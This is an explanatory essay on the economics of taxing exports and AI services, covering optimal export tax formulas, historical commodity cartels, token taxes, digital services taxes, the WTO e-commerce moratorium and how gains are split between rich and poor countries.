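When a mine exports another tonne, it slightly lowers the price that the country's other mines receive, but its owner has no incentive to take their loss into account. Costinot and Werning (2026), in *Should We Tax Trade?*, treat the case for taxing trade as Pigouvian: a tax should make people pay for the harm their choices do to others, as a pollution tax does. If demand for a country's exports has an elasticity of 14, selling 1% more lowers the price by about a fourteenth of 1%. Each extra dollar of exports therefore costs other exporters about 7 cents, so the best tax is about 7%.

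In general, for a country with market share s, where Ed is the world's demand elasticity and Er is rivals' supply elasticity:

best export tax, as a share of the buyer's price = s ÷ (Ed + (1 − s) × Er)

With Ed at 0.5 and Er at 1, a 10% share gives a tax of about 7%, and a 70% share gives 87.5%. The higher tax would not work, because it would raise the price to eight times what the mines receive. At that price, buyers would want only about 35 units, while rivals would offer 240.

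Using the market share from before the tax is a mistake, because the formula applies to the share and elasticities that the country will have once the tax is in place. If the mines receive $100 a unit and supply as much as buyers want at that price, the best tax is about $58. Buyers then pay $158, the country's sales fall from 70 units to 32, and its market share falls to about 40%. The tax is 37% of the buyer's price, which matches the formula's result for that smaller share.

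Over a decade or more, rivals open mines and buyers redesign their products, so both elasticities rise. The table shows the best tax for the same country in the short and long run, starting from 70 units at $100.

| | First few years | After a decade or more |
|---|---|---|
| Demand elasticity | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Rivals' supply elasticity | 1 | 3 |
| Best tax per unit | $58 | $15 |
| Price buyers pay | $158 | $115 |
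| Units sold | 32 | 35 |
| Tax revenue | About $1,860 | About $530 |

A government that kept the $58 tax for a decade would sell nothing. It could start with a high rate and cut it over time, but the high initial rate would give rivals a reason to mine.

In 1974 Jamaica introduced a levy on bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and tied it to the price of aluminium. Its yearly bauxite revenue rose from about $25 million to about $170 million, but the aluminium companies shifted their expansion to countries such as Guinea, Australia and Brazil. Jamaica's output fell from about 15 million tonnes in 1974 to about 6 million in 1985, though a weak aluminium market also contributed.

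### Why taxing every export is like taxing every import

A government might prefer to tax all exports at one rate, which is simpler and leaves companies less room to lobby. Abba Lerner showed in 1936 that this has the same effect as a uniform tariff on all imports, a result known as Lerner symmetry.

If a country sells coffee at $4 a kilogram and buys phones at $400, a farmer needs to sell 100 kilograms of coffee to buy a phone. A 25% import tariff raises the phone's price to $500, so the farmer needs to sell 125 kilograms. If the government instead takes $0.80 of each $4 as an export tax, the farmer receives $3.20 a kilogram and again needs to sell 125 kilograms. The export tax therefore makes every import, including any AI they buy, less affordable for exporters.

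*The Economics of Tariffs* (Ossa and Redding, 2026) describes trade as a technology that turns what a country produces into what it consumes, so taxing exports has the same effect as taxing imports. This equivalence assumes that trade balances over time and that the government spends the revenue in the same way in both cases. It can fail if the country has large foreign debts or foreigners own many of its companies.

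Under Lerner symmetry, a uniform export tax has the same effect as a uniform import tariff. Ossa and Redding explain that economies large enough to affect world prices can shift part of a tariff's burden abroad, though they lose some trade. A small country that cannot affect any world price gains nothing from either tax. To gain from an export tax, a government should tax only the few goods in which its country has a large market share, not goods such as shirts and coffee in which its share is small.

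### If the buying country collects the tax

An AI-rich economy could charge the tax itself, as a tariff on the goods it imports, and send the money to the countries that sold them. The price rises by the same amount whoever collects the tax, so the only difference is where the money goes.

Suppose a $10 tax raises the price of a mineral from $100 to $108, leaving the mines with $98. Before counting lost sales, the exporting country gains $8 a unit if its own government collects the tax. It loses $2 a unit if the buyer's government collects the tax and keeps it, and gains $3 if that government sends back half. To avoid a loss, the exporting country must receive at least the share of the tax that its mines bear, which is 20% here.

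When the buying country collects the tax, exporters don't have to agree on a common rate or police each other. A tariff on copper from every country, for example, leaves importers with no untaxed foreign supplier. But the money then depends on the goodwill of the buyer's legislature, which could stop paying at any time.

Governments have both taxed their own exports and shared the taxes they collect from foreign workers. From 2006 to 2015, the United States dropped its duties on Canadian softwood lumber, and Canada charged an export tax of up to 15% when lumber prices were low. This gave American sawmills some protection and let Canada keep the revenue. The Swiss canton of Geneva taxes the wages of people who live in France and work in Geneva, then sends 3.5% of their gross pay, more than 300 million francs a year, to the French districts where they live. In the 1970s the economist Jagdish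 Bhagwati proposed a similar arrangement, in which rich countries would collect a surtax on the incomes of skilled migrants from poor countries. Geneva's payments are probably the best model for care work, where the seller's government can't see the sale.

### What happened when exporters squeezed their buyers

**Oil.** The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) limits output rather than taxing exports, but either policy raises the price buyers pay. Its members produced about half the world's oil when the price rose from about $3 a barrel in 1973 to nearly $12 in 1974. By 1980 the price was above $35. In response, power stations switched fuels, cars became more efficient and companies drilled in the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico. OPEC's output fell from about 31 million barrels a day in 1979 to about 16 million in 1985. Saudi Arabia had cut its own output by about two-thirds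 to support the price, and when it stopped, the average price fell from about $27 in 1985 to $14 in 1986.

OPEC is still the best evidence that sellers can take a large share of other countries' income, since high oil prices lasted 12 years. The Argument notes that a few Gulf countries turned their oil income into broadly high living standards, while many resource exporters got a rich elite and weak institutions.

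Indonesia has banned raw nickel exports since 2020, which works like an export tax too high for anyone to pay. The ban lowered the price of ore inside Indonesia, which drew in smelters. The country's exports of nickel products rose from about $3 billion in 2017 to over $30 billion in 2022, and it now mines more than half the world's nickel.

Foreign buyers did not pay for this through higher prices, because Indonesia produced so much nickel that the average price fell from about $26,000 a tonne in 2022 to about $17,000 in 2024, and mines in Australia and New Caledonia closed. Chinese companies control about three-quarters of Indonesia's refining capacity, so much of the profit goes to them. Indonesia's experience is evidence that a country can use its ore to attract factories, but not that it can tax rich customers.

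The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, a metal used in batteries. The country stopped exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban in October with quotas of 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, less than half of the roughly 220,000 tonnes it produced in 2024. The price rose from about $22,000 a tonne in February 2025 to about $48,000 by November.

At those prices, the quota would bring in about $4.6 billion a year, compared with $4.8 billion for the 2024 output at the old price. Congo would earn nearly as much and still have most of its cobalt to sell later. However, the companies that hold the quota receive the extra money. Foreign firms such as China's CMOC and Switzerland's Glencore run the largest mines, and Congo's royalty on cobalt is 10%. The government therefore gets $2,600 of a $26,000-a-tonne price rise, or about $250 million a year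 on the full quota. An export tax that captured the whole rise would collect ten times as much.

Buyers are already turning to alternatives. Nearly half of the electric-car batteries sold in 2024 contained no cobalt, and Indonesia's output of cobalt, a by-product of its nickel production, is rising each year.

Rare earths are metals used in the magnets of electric motors, hard drives and missiles. China mined about 97% of the world's supply in 2010, when it cut its export quotas by 40%. Some prices rose tenfold within a year, then fell most of the way back as factories used less of the metals, smugglers evaded the quotas and mines opened in Australia and the United States.

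China tried again in April 2025, after American tariffs rose, by requiring licences to export seven rare earths. Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for a week. China announced much wider controls in October, then agreed to suspend those for a year, while the United States cut one of its tariffs on Chinese goods from 20% to 10%. Goods like rare earths are far more useful for winning concessions than for raising money. American imports of rare-earth metals and compounds were worth only about $170 million in 2024, so doubling the price without losing any sales would have earned China another $170 million, far less than American manufacturers stood to lose.

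### Retaliation

In March 2025 the Canadian province of Ontario put a 25% surcharge on the electricity it sells to three American states, in response to American tariffs. President Trump threatened to double the tariff on Canadian steel and aluminium to 50%, and Ontario suspended the surcharge a day after it began.

A country that taxes its exports can lose far more than it gains if the buyer retaliates. For example, a country might make an extra $200 million a year by taxing a mineral while also selling the same buyer $8 billion of other goods. If the buyer puts a 10% tariff on those goods and the sellers bear 60% of it, the country loses $480 million. Retaliating against the mineral itself would hurt the buyer, but most countries export other goods that the buyer can target.

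Retaliation could go beyond tariffs. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* considers what Washington might do to allies that tried to build their own frontier AI, including sweeping tariffs, less intelligence sharing and a block on Nvidia chips. Washington could use the same measures against a country that taxed its mineral exports. An AI-rich economy can also charge more for its own scarce exports. IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* treats the American charge of 15% on some chip sales to China as a model for an AI tax. Few countries have as large a share of any market as the United States has of advanced AI chips.

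### Cartels that break up

Countries with small market shares could gain much more by acting together. Seven countries that each sell 10% of a mineral have the same combined share as the country in the table, and could agree on the same $58 tax. But each would then be tempted to leave the agreement, because a member that dropped its tax could produce as much as it could mine at $100 per unit, sell it at nearly $158, and keep the difference.

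In 1974 several Latin American countries, including Panama, Costa Rica and Honduras, tried to form a banana cartel with an export tax of $1 a box. Ecuador, the largest exporter, stayed out, and the fruit companies resisted. One of them, United Brands, paid a $1.25 million bribe in Honduras, which cut its tax to 25 cents.

Ivory Coast and Ghana had a better chance with cocoa, because together they grew over half of the world's supply. From the 2020–21 season they charged buyers an extra $400 a tonne to raise farmers' incomes. Buyers responded by cutting a separate premium they paid for the quality of those countries' beans, which cancelled part of the gain. An agreement therefore has to cover the whole price, not just an added charge.

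### Substitutes that AI might create

The long-run elasticities in the table assume that people look for substitutes at about the usual pace. AI could speed this up, for example by finding materials that need less cobalt or designing magnets without rare earths. Leicht expects tourism and some handmade goods to stay scarce and valuable, but he warns that AI may supply products that are almost as good and much cheaper. The export earnings of countries without frontier AI would then buy a shrinking share of world output.

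Diamonds are an example of an export losing value to a substitute, although AI had little to do with it. They make up about 80% of Botswana's exports. Laboratories learned to grow stones that a buyer can't tell from mined ones without special equipment, and prices fell. Botswana's economy shrank by about 3% in 2024, partly because of the lower prices and partly because Chinese demand was weak. An export tax would have made the mined stones even less competitive.

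The tax may raise the most money in the early years of an AI boom, which suggests collecting it soon and saving the proceeds. A fund that invested them in foreign companies would keep earning after buyers had switched to substitutes.

### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid export bans and quotas but permit export taxes, unless a country gave up that right when it joined. China gave it up for most goods, and in 2014 it lost a WTO case over its rare-earth export quotas and taxes. In 2022 Indonesia lost a case over its nickel export ban. It appealed to a WTO court that has had no judges since 2020, so the ruling has no force for now.

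Bilateral deals are limiting some countries' ability to tax or restrict exports. In October 2025 Malaysia promised the United States that it would not ban or limit exports of rare earths and other critical minerals to American buyers. Governments that have given up export taxes can sometimes charge a royalty on everything a mine produces instead. If nearly all of the output goes abroad, the royalty has almost the same effect on price as an export tax, and it rarely violates WTO rules because it treats domestic and foreign buyers alike.

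### The trouble with taxing services

Language lessons by video are harder to trace and tax than minerals, which have to pass through a port where an official can weigh them. The customer may pay an American platform, which may pay the teacher's account in a third country. Most sales-tax systems also deliberately exempt exported services, so a government would have to reverse a long-standing policy to tax them.

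Banks can collect some of the tax, as they do in Pakistan, where they deduct 0.25% from the foreign earnings of registered IT companies and freelancers as the money arrives. A much higher rate would encourage people to leave their earnings abroad. It would probably also lose Pakistan customers, since its programmers compete with those of many other countries and increasingly with AI.

Low market share is the bigger obstacle. No country sells 70% of the world's language lessons or therapy sessions, so buyers would bear hardly any of the tax. A few individual performers have no close substitute, but they can move to a country without the tax. Services are easier to tax when the customer has to come to the seller, as with gorilla-trekking permits, hospital stays and care homes.

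## Taxing AI services where they are used

Few countries sell enough of any scarce good to tax foreign buyers, but almost every country buys AI services and can tax those purchases without permission from the seller's government. However, the seller may add the tax to its price, leaving the country's own people to pay it.

### Three governments, one sale

Suppose a household in Ghana pays an American company $240 a year for a chatbot. The company runs the model in a rented data centre in Malaysia, spends $100 of the money on computing there, and keeps $48 as profit. Three governments could tax this sale. The rates below are only illustrative.

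| Tax | What it falls on | Amount | Who collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax at 21% | $48 of profit | $10 | United States |
| Tax on computation at 10% | $100 of computing | $10 | Malaysia |
| Tax on use at 10% | $240 subscription | $24 | Ghana |

A company normally pays **corporate tax** where it is resident or has a fixed place of business, such as an office. A company that serves Ghana over the internet may meet neither condition there. It can also move its profits to another country. If an Irish subsidiary owned the software and received the $48, Ireland would collect about $7 at its 15% rate for large groups. Governments have negotiated for years over letting customers' countries tax a share of the biggest companies' profits, but Jose (2026) reports in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* that these efforts have stalled.

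A tax on computation would apply to the operations that chips perform, so the money would go to the country with the data centre. The 150 or so countries with virtually no AI compute would get little or nothing, and developers could avoid the tax by moving their work to places without it.

Customers rarely move to another country to save on a subscription, so a tax on use is harder to avoid. Value-added tax (VAT) on foreign digital services already works this way. A government can also require businesses to withhold part of what they pay foreign suppliers and send it to the tax office, although tax treaties often limit the rate.

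### How a token tax would work

AI models read and write text in tokens (words or fragments of words), and developers often charge businesses by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose in *Position* that governments tax these charges where the customer is.

The tax would be a percentage of the bill. At 10%, a developer that charged $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents to the customer's government. It would apply only to sales to final consumers, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt, as would developers with revenue below a threshold. Rates would vary by model and language, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. If a message in Amharic took three times as many tokens as its English translation, the Amharic speaker would pay three times as much tax under a single rate.

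Irwin and colleagues want the cloud company that runs a model to log tokens, work out the tax and report it to the government. Cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use. Their reports would give tax officials a figure that did not come from the developer. But some companies, such as Google, both develop models and own the data centres, so they would be reporting on themselves.

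Irwin and colleagues would give the tax revenue to the country where the developer bills the user, but they say little about how to establish which country that is. One method comes from European VAT rules, which generally ask sellers of digital services for two pieces of evidence that agree, such as a billing address and the country of a bank card. Developers usually have this information but cloud companies usually don't, so both would have to report. Users of free chatbots aren't billed, so a percentage tax would raise nothing from them.

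Enforcement would have three stages:

1. Auditors would compare the developer's token count with the cloud company's logs, without seeing inside the model.
2. If they couldn't verify the count, they would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway has long taxed oil companies in a similar way, using a standard oil price instead of the one each company reports.
3. If that failed too, the developer would have to show outside auditors how the model generates its text.

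Auditors would need to check whether a developer had split the same text into fewer tokens when reporting to the government, secretly substituted a cheaper model, or misreported the hidden tokens that a model produces while it works out an answer. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two stages, so a tax introduced now would depend on the third. Few poor countries could force an American company to open its models to inspection. Companies that run downloaded models on their own machines would escape all three stages unless governments tracked who owns advanced chips.

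Much of this system may be unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the bill, because an honest invoice is enough to calculate it and tax officials already know how to audit invoices. Token counts would matter more for a fixed charge per token. Irwin and colleagues do not seem to distinguish the two taxes when they argue that a token tax would raise a steady amount even if a developer halved the computing needed for the same output. That is true of a fixed charge, but revenue from a percentage tax would fall if competition led the developer to pass the savings on to customers.

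Irwin and colleagues claim that the tax would help countries without compute, because they would collect revenue on AI that runs elsewhere. These countries would collect the tax, but it would raise very little at first. A country of 50 million people where two in every thousand use a chatbot, roughly the rate in low-income countries in 2025, would have 100,000 users. If a tenth of them paid $240 a year, a 10% tax would raise $240,000, or about half a cent per person. Revenue would grow as more people paid for AI, but cheaper models would slow that growth.

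### Claims on profits that companies book abroad

The profits on AI sales could be worth more to a government than a small tax on use, if it could find them. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, models how productive AI would have to become before a government could use AI's profits to pay for a transfer worth 11% of GDP. The answer depends heavily on public capture, the share of AI-related capital income that the government obtains through taxes, fees or ownership:

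required AI productivity = constant × (public capture)^−0.66

Productivity here means how well AI performs the tasks that machines can do, compared with automation before AI. With American figures and the current capture rate of about 14.5%, AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive. With a capture rate of 33%, 3.2 times would be enough. If a country that imports its AI captured only 2%, AI would have to be about 21 times as productive by the same formula, which would still use American figures for everything else.

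Nayebi thinks that for countries that import AI, the tax rate often matters less than the ability to find the income. These countries need withholding taxes, rules that make companies report their local AI revenue, and audits coordinated with other governments. Otherwise companies can earn money from local users and report it in another country.

Nayebi also rejects the idea that the country hosting an AI company has the only legitimate claim on its profits, because the company may depend on workers, data, minerals and users in many other countries. Capture should therefore include only what a government keeps after meeting legitimate foreign claims. If the United States captured 33% of AI income and passed a quarter of that to other countries, its capture rate would fall to about 25%. This would be a real but fairly modest cost to Americans, since AI would have to be about 3.9 times as productive,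 up from 3.2, to pay for the same transfer at home.

The model doesn't show how to divide the money between countries, and it leaves out strategic profit shifting, which is probably the importer's biggest problem. Here it mainly shows that a poor country can't simply wait for better AI to fix its public finances.

### Who bears a tax on imported AI

Under the incidence rule from the mineral example, buyers bear more of a tax when supply is elastic. The elasticity of AI supply depends on how much competition sellers face.

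If many companies sell similar services at cost, and each extra user costs the same to serve, no seller can absorb a tax without making a loss. Local users therefore pay the whole tax through higher prices.

A single seller already charges more than its costs, and it can accept a smaller margin to keep customers. Suppose its cost per user is c, the tax per user is t, and demand falls in a straight line until nobody buys at price a. The seller's profit is (p − c − t) × (a − p), multiplied by a constant, and the price that makes this largest is:

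p = (a + c + t) ÷ 2

Each extra dollar of tax therefore raises the price by 50 cents. The table applies both cases to a country where the number of subscribers, in thousands, is 50 minus the monthly price in dollars. Serving each subscriber costs $10 a month, and the government charges a $4 tax.

| | Competing sellers | Single seller |
|---|---|---|
| Price before the tax | $10 | $30 |
| Price after the tax | $14 | $32 |
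| Subscribers before the tax | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Subscribers after the tax | 36,000 | 18,000 |
| Monthly tax revenue | $144,000 | $72,000 |
| Monthly loss to users | $152,000 | $38,000 |
| Net effect on the country | −$8,000 | +$34,000 |

With competition, the government raises twice as much, but all of it comes from its own people. With a single seller, the country gains overall because much of the tax comes out of a foreign company's profit. Monopoly still isn't good for the country, since its users would be far better off paying $10 without a tax than $30.

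A percentage tax is harder on a single seller because the tax grows whenever the seller raises its price. In the example, a 10% tax added to the seller's price raises the customer's price from $30 to $30.50 while the government collects $2.77, so users bear only 18% of the tax.

These results hold only if the seller sets a separate price for each country. A company with one worldwide price would pass on the whole tax, as it would a tariff, even if it had no rivals. Townhall's *Brussels’ Spending Ambitions Are No Excuse to Tax American Innovation* (2026), an opinion column that opposes such taxes, reports that after Britain introduced a 2% tax in 2020, Google added a 2% surcharge to advertising served there and Amazon raised its fees for British sellers. But a surcharge doesn't show who bore the tax, because advertisers with fixed budgets may have bid less for each advert.

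In a poor country that imports AI services, local users would probably bear most of the tax. Many of them can switch to cheap or free models, so sellers have little profit margin to give up. The tax could still be fair, because people who pay for a chatbot in a low-income country are usually much richer than their neighbours. But it would redistribute money within the country and bring in little from AI-rich economies.

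### What existing taxes have raised

A **digital services tax** is a tax on large technology companies' revenue from local users, usually at 2% or 3%. Britain's raised £358 million in its first year, 2020–21, and about £680 million in 2023–24. France's 3% tax raised €277 million in 2019 and about €680 million in 2023. According to Townhall, American companies pay $2.96 billion a year in these taxes worldwide. Kenya introduced a 1.5% tax in 2021 and replaced it at the end of 2024 with an effective 3% tax on revenue.

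Because these taxes apply to revenue, companies owe them even when they lose money. This suits governments that want to tax AI developers that are spending heavily on growth. But for a company with a 5% profit margin, a 3% tax on all its revenue would take 60% of its profit.

Most existing taxes cover advertising, online marketplaces and social media, so they miss chatbot subscriptions. The European Union may tax these too. In November 2026 António Costa, president of the European Council, proposed a 3% tax across the EU on companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million and at least €50 million of digital revenue in Europe, according to The Standard's *EU proposes tax on Big Tech to boost budget*. The European Commission estimated that the tax could raise €5.9 billion a year without AI companies, and it was considering whether to include them, according to InfoCom's *Διατλαντικές αντιδράσεις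 στον προτεινόμενο ψηφιακό φόρο της ΕΕ* (2026). Every member state must agree to the proposal, and Ireland opposes it, arguing that companies would pass on the cost.

**VAT on foreign digital sales** has caused less trouble. Foreign companies register with the local tax office, add the normal rate to their prices and pass on the tax they collect. Indonesia's 11% VAT on these services, which range from films to software, raised about 8.4 trillion rupiah (roughly $530 million) in 2024, more than double its 2021 revenue. That is a little under $2 per Indonesian.

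VAT already does much of what Irwin and colleagues want from a token tax. It falls on final consumers, because registered businesses can normally reclaim what they pay, and the revenue goes to the customer's country. If a country requires foreign AI companies to collect a 16% VAT, it raises more per subscription than it would from a 10% token tax, without anyone having to count tokens. A government that wanted more revenue could charge a higher rate on AI.

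### American retaliation

The United States treats digital services taxes as discrimination because the companies large enough to pay them are mostly American. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada days before the first payments of its tax were due, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. India had abolished the last of its levies on foreign digital companies that April, while it was seeking a trade deal.

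In June 2026, Trump threatened a "100% TARIFF on any and all Goods" from any country that imposed a digital services tax, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). He made the threat a day after the EU ratified its trade deal with the United States (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026).

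The threat may be harder to carry out than it sounds. Xinhua reports that in February the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and that their replacement could last only 150 days. Other American trade laws generally require an investigation before the government can impose tariffs. But a small exporter may not want to risk retaliation, which could cost it far more than the tax would raise, as with export taxes.

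The United States has also written its objections into trade deals. Jose describes an analysis of American tariff deals with nine partners, which found that the United States used the threat of higher tariffs on other goods to seek commitments on digital taxes and duties. Governments that signed to protect their garment or farm exports may have given up some of their rights to tax AI while they still had little of it to tax.

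Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries introduce a token tax together, citing the EU, which passed privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. But the EU shelved a similar digital tax plan from 2018 while global negotiations went on, and the US State Department repeated its opposition in November 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*. A group of low-income countries would probably find it harder to introduce such a tax than the EU, which has 27 mostly rich members and a huge joint market. Ordinary VAT is the safer choice, because it treats local and foreign sellers alike.

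### Customs duties on digital services

A government could also treat foreign AI as an import and charge a customs duty on it. In 1998, WTO members promised not to impose duties on "electronic transmissions", and they renewed this moratorium roughly every two years. The moratorium was a political commitment, so members could not bring a WTO case against a country just for breaking it.

WTO members never agreed what their moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions covered. Some developing countries said it covered only the signal, which would have let them tax the film or software being sent. A mixed group of richer and poorer economies said it covered the content too. Jose reports that Indonesia, which held the narrow view, created a customs category for software sent electronically but kept the rate at zero, and later agreed with the United States to abolish the category.

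The moratorium expired after the WTO's ministerial meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. In its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030. According to Jose's more balanced account, both countries also wanted an extension, but for the usual two years.

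WTO members have since tried to rebuild the ban in smaller groups. Twenty-three promised not to charge each other duties from May 2026, and 67 agreed on a way to start applying a separate e-commerce agreement that includes a permanent ban. The WTO's General Council met again in October without reaching a decision (McLoone, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). Countries that are outside these arrangements and have no trade deal forbidding it can now charge duties on AI services, but in July Ambey (2026, *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses*) found little sign that any were rushing to do so.

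The UN's trade and development agency estimated that the moratorium could cost developing countries nearly $25 billion a year in potential revenue, according to Business Standard's *India should avoid digital tariffs despite WTO moratorium lapse*. Estimates in other studies are much lower. Duties would also be awkward to collect, because customs officers would have to decide what the product is, what it is worth, when it arrived and where it came from. In the Ghanaian example, an American model running on chips in Malaysia answers the question.

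The moratorium covered only customs duties, so governments could charge VAT on foreign AI all along. For a country that imports all its AI, a 10% duty and a 10% consumption tax would fall on the same sales and raise the same amount, but the consumption tax is easier to collect. A duty has a different effect only where there are local AI companies to protect. South Africa has argued for such protection, while India now has more to lose from it. India's digitally delivered exports reached $328 billion in 2025, and it supported extending the moratorium until 2030 after years of opposing it.

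### Does the tax slow adoption where AI is most needed?

The main objection to taxing AI use is that it discourages businesses from using a tool for producing other things, and the lost output can be worth more than the revenue. The damage would be greatest in poor countries, where AI might make up for a shortage of teachers, doctors and accountants.

Low wages make this worse. Suppose a $20 subscription saves an office worker ten hours a month. An American firm that pays $40 an hour saves $400, so it would keep the subscription after a 10% tax. A firm that pays $2.10 an hour saves only $21. The tax raises the price to $22, so the firm cancels and the government collects nothing.

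Irwin and colleagues reply that their tax would exempt business use, and that governments could wait to phase the tax in until AI was transforming the economy. Economists have long favored a similar approach, taxing what people consume rather than what firms use to produce it. The exemption would work well for a registered company with an accountant. But an informal trader who uses a chatbot to check prices looks like a household customer, so the exemption would miss many of the people the objection is about.

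The revenue could also pay for things that AI users need, such as electricity and internet access, but that depends on how much the tax raises, and $240,000 a year would connect very few villages. A low-income country would do better to apply its ordinary VAT to large foreign sellers, exempt the cheapest plans, and delay any special tax on AI until many more of its people pay for AI services.

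## Why wealthier countries gain more

A 10% tax on chatbot subscriptions that raises half a cent per person in a low-income country could raise about a hundred times as much per person in a rich one. Most schemes for sharing AI's income have similar gaps, which suggests that benefit-sharing gives the most to countries that are already wealthy.

The Windfall Trust comes closest to explaining why wealthier countries gain more. It argues that the countries most exposed to disruption from AI often lack a tax base to cushion job losses, institutions that can adapt, and the geopolitical leverage to demand a share of the gains. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that few countries are ready for advanced AI, so its gains would reach a narrow part of the world. Both arguments are about AI in general. Nobody appears to have tested whether wealthier countries gain more under each kind of scheme, and the answer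 depends on the scheme and on whether gains are measured in dollars, shares of income or welfare.

### Chips and computing power

Restraint payments go to countries that smugglers already use, and smugglers need a place where a large order of AI chips looks normal. A trading company in Malaysia can order thousands of chips without much notice because real data centres there place orders of that size. The same order from a country with no large data centre would make an honest exporter suspicious. The five countries that the United States singled out in November 2026 are all high- or upper-middle-income.

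Among countries that have the traffic, income has much less effect on the size of the payment. If lower wages for inspectors cut the transit state's enforcement cost in the earlier example from $40 million to $10 million a year, its payment would fall from $325 million to about $303 million. Most of the inequality therefore comes from which countries receive an offer.

The value of donated compute depends on how much of it the recipient can use. Suppose a donor gives three countries $10 of compute per person. The richest, with an average income of $50,000, uses 80% of it. The middle-income country, at $5,000, uses 40%, and the poorest, at $1,000, uses 10% because it lacks power, network links and engineers. The gift is worth $8, $4 and $1 per person. As a share of average income, though, the poorest country still gains the most, 0.1% compared with 0.016% for the richest.

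Adan and colleagues set out prerequisites for readiness among "Global Majority" states, broadly those of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Requiring recipients to meet such conditions first would prevent waste, but the countries with the least infrastructure would receive help last unless somebody paid to build what they lack.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that cheap land and labour do little to help poor countries attract data centres, because computing equipment accounts for most of the cost and sells at similar prices everywhere. Speed matters far more, since a one-year delay costs an American facility more than a doubling of electricity prices would. This favours countries with spare power and quick permits. A low average income does not rule a country out, however, as India comes fifth in Carnegie's ranking of sites.

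Political opposition in the United States could send some projects abroad. *What can poor countries sell in the AI age* reports that opponents blocked or delayed more than 75 American data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. But it predicts that companies will choose the Gulf over Ghana. A poor country's spare power also tends to disappear as its economy grows. The paper describes how Ethiopia sold surplus hydropower to bitcoin miners, earning about $220 million in its best year, but began winding down the contracts within three years because its own people needed the electricity.

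Hosting data centers doesn't pay especially well. A very large campus employs 100 to 200 people, and the operator keeps most of the margin. A government that wanted more would have to negotiate with the operator, usually while competing with other governments offering tax breaks.

### Taxes on trade and on AI use

An export tax raises more money in countries that export more. Suppose the same three countries export $20,000, $2,000 and $200 per person each year, and foreign buyers bear all of a 10% tax. If sales don't fall, the tax yields $2,000, $200 and $20 per person. That is 4% of income in the richest and middle countries and 2% in the poorest.

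The richest country receives 100 times as much per person as the poorest, but only twice as much relative to income. The difference relative to income arises because the poorest country exports a fifth of its income, while the others export two-fifths. If the poorest country also exported two-fifths, both would gain the same percentage of income, but the richest would still receive 50 times as much per person.

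The table repeats the calculation for real countries, using rounded World Bank figures for 2024.

| Country | Income per head (GDP) | Exports per head | Yield of a 10% tax per head | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $91,000 | $162,000 | $16,200 | 18% |
| Germany | $56,000 | $23,500 | $2,350 | 4% |
| Vietnam | $4,700 | $4,200 | $420 | 9% |
| India | $2,700 | $570 | $57 | 2% |
| Zambia | $1,200 | $480 | $48 | 4% |
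| Ethiopia | $1,100 | $80 | $8 | 0.7% |

Among these countries, richer ones would always gain more in dollars, but not always as a share of income. By that second measure, Vietnam would gain twice as much as Germany, and Zambia, which sells copper, would gain as much as Germany and much more than India. How much a country trades depends on its size, location and products as well as its wealth.

These yields are far too high to expect in practice. No country can make foreigners bear a tax on everything it sells, and some of these exports don't go to AI-rich economies. Singapore's figure is especially misleading, because many of its exports contain imported parts or only pass through its port, and a 10% tax would drive much of that trade elsewhere. Zambia would lose sales too, since it mines only a few per cent of the world's copper.

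The revenue from a tax on AI use depends on how much people spend. If the three invented countries used ChatGPT as much as the average high-, upper-middle- and low-income country did in April 2025, and a tenth of users paid $240 a year, a 10% tax would raise about 56 cents, 11 cents and half a cent per person a year, respectively. The middle-income country would gain most relative to income, but all three sums are tiny. The assumption that a tenth of users pay is generous to the poorest country, where few people could afford that price. Local users would bear much of the tax, so even the half-cent overstates the money coming from abroad.

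### Dollars, shares of income and welfare

The table compares the schemes using three invented countries. Each cell shows the yearly gain per person, with the gain as a share of income in brackets.

| Scheme | Income $50,000 | Income $5,000 | Income $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% export tax that buyers bear | $2,000 (4%) | $200 (4%) | $20 (2%) |
| $10 of donated compute | $8 (0.016%) | $4 (0.08%) | $1 (0.1%) |
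| 10% tax on AI subscriptions, before counting who bears it | $0.56 (0.001%) | $0.11 (0.002%) | $0.005 (0.0005%) |
| Restraint payment | Depends on smuggling | Depends on smuggling | Usually nothing |

The richer country always gains more in dollars, but relative to income, the poorest country gains the most from the donated compute and the least from each of the two taxes.

Comparing gains in welfare requires a further assumption about how much more $20 matters to somebody living on $1,000 a year than to somebody living on $50,000. Economists often weight each dollar by income raised to a negative power. With a power of −1, a dollar counts 50 times as much in the poorest country as in the richest, which gives the same ranking as shares of income. The British Treasury's guidance on public spending uses −1.3, and some economists prefer −2, which gives much more weight to helping the poor.

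The table applies these weights to the export tax. It converts each gain into the number of dollars that would do as much good in the richest country.

| Strength of the weighting | Income $50,000 | Income $5,000 | Income $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $200 | $20 |
| 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 1.3 | $2,000 | About $4,000 | About $3,200 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |

If the elasticity of marginal utility (how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises) is about 1.2 or more, the poorest country gains more welfare per head than the richest, even though it receives a hundredth of the money. This assumes the money reaches ordinary people. A payment to a customs ministry may not, in which case the calculated welfare gain doesn't occur.

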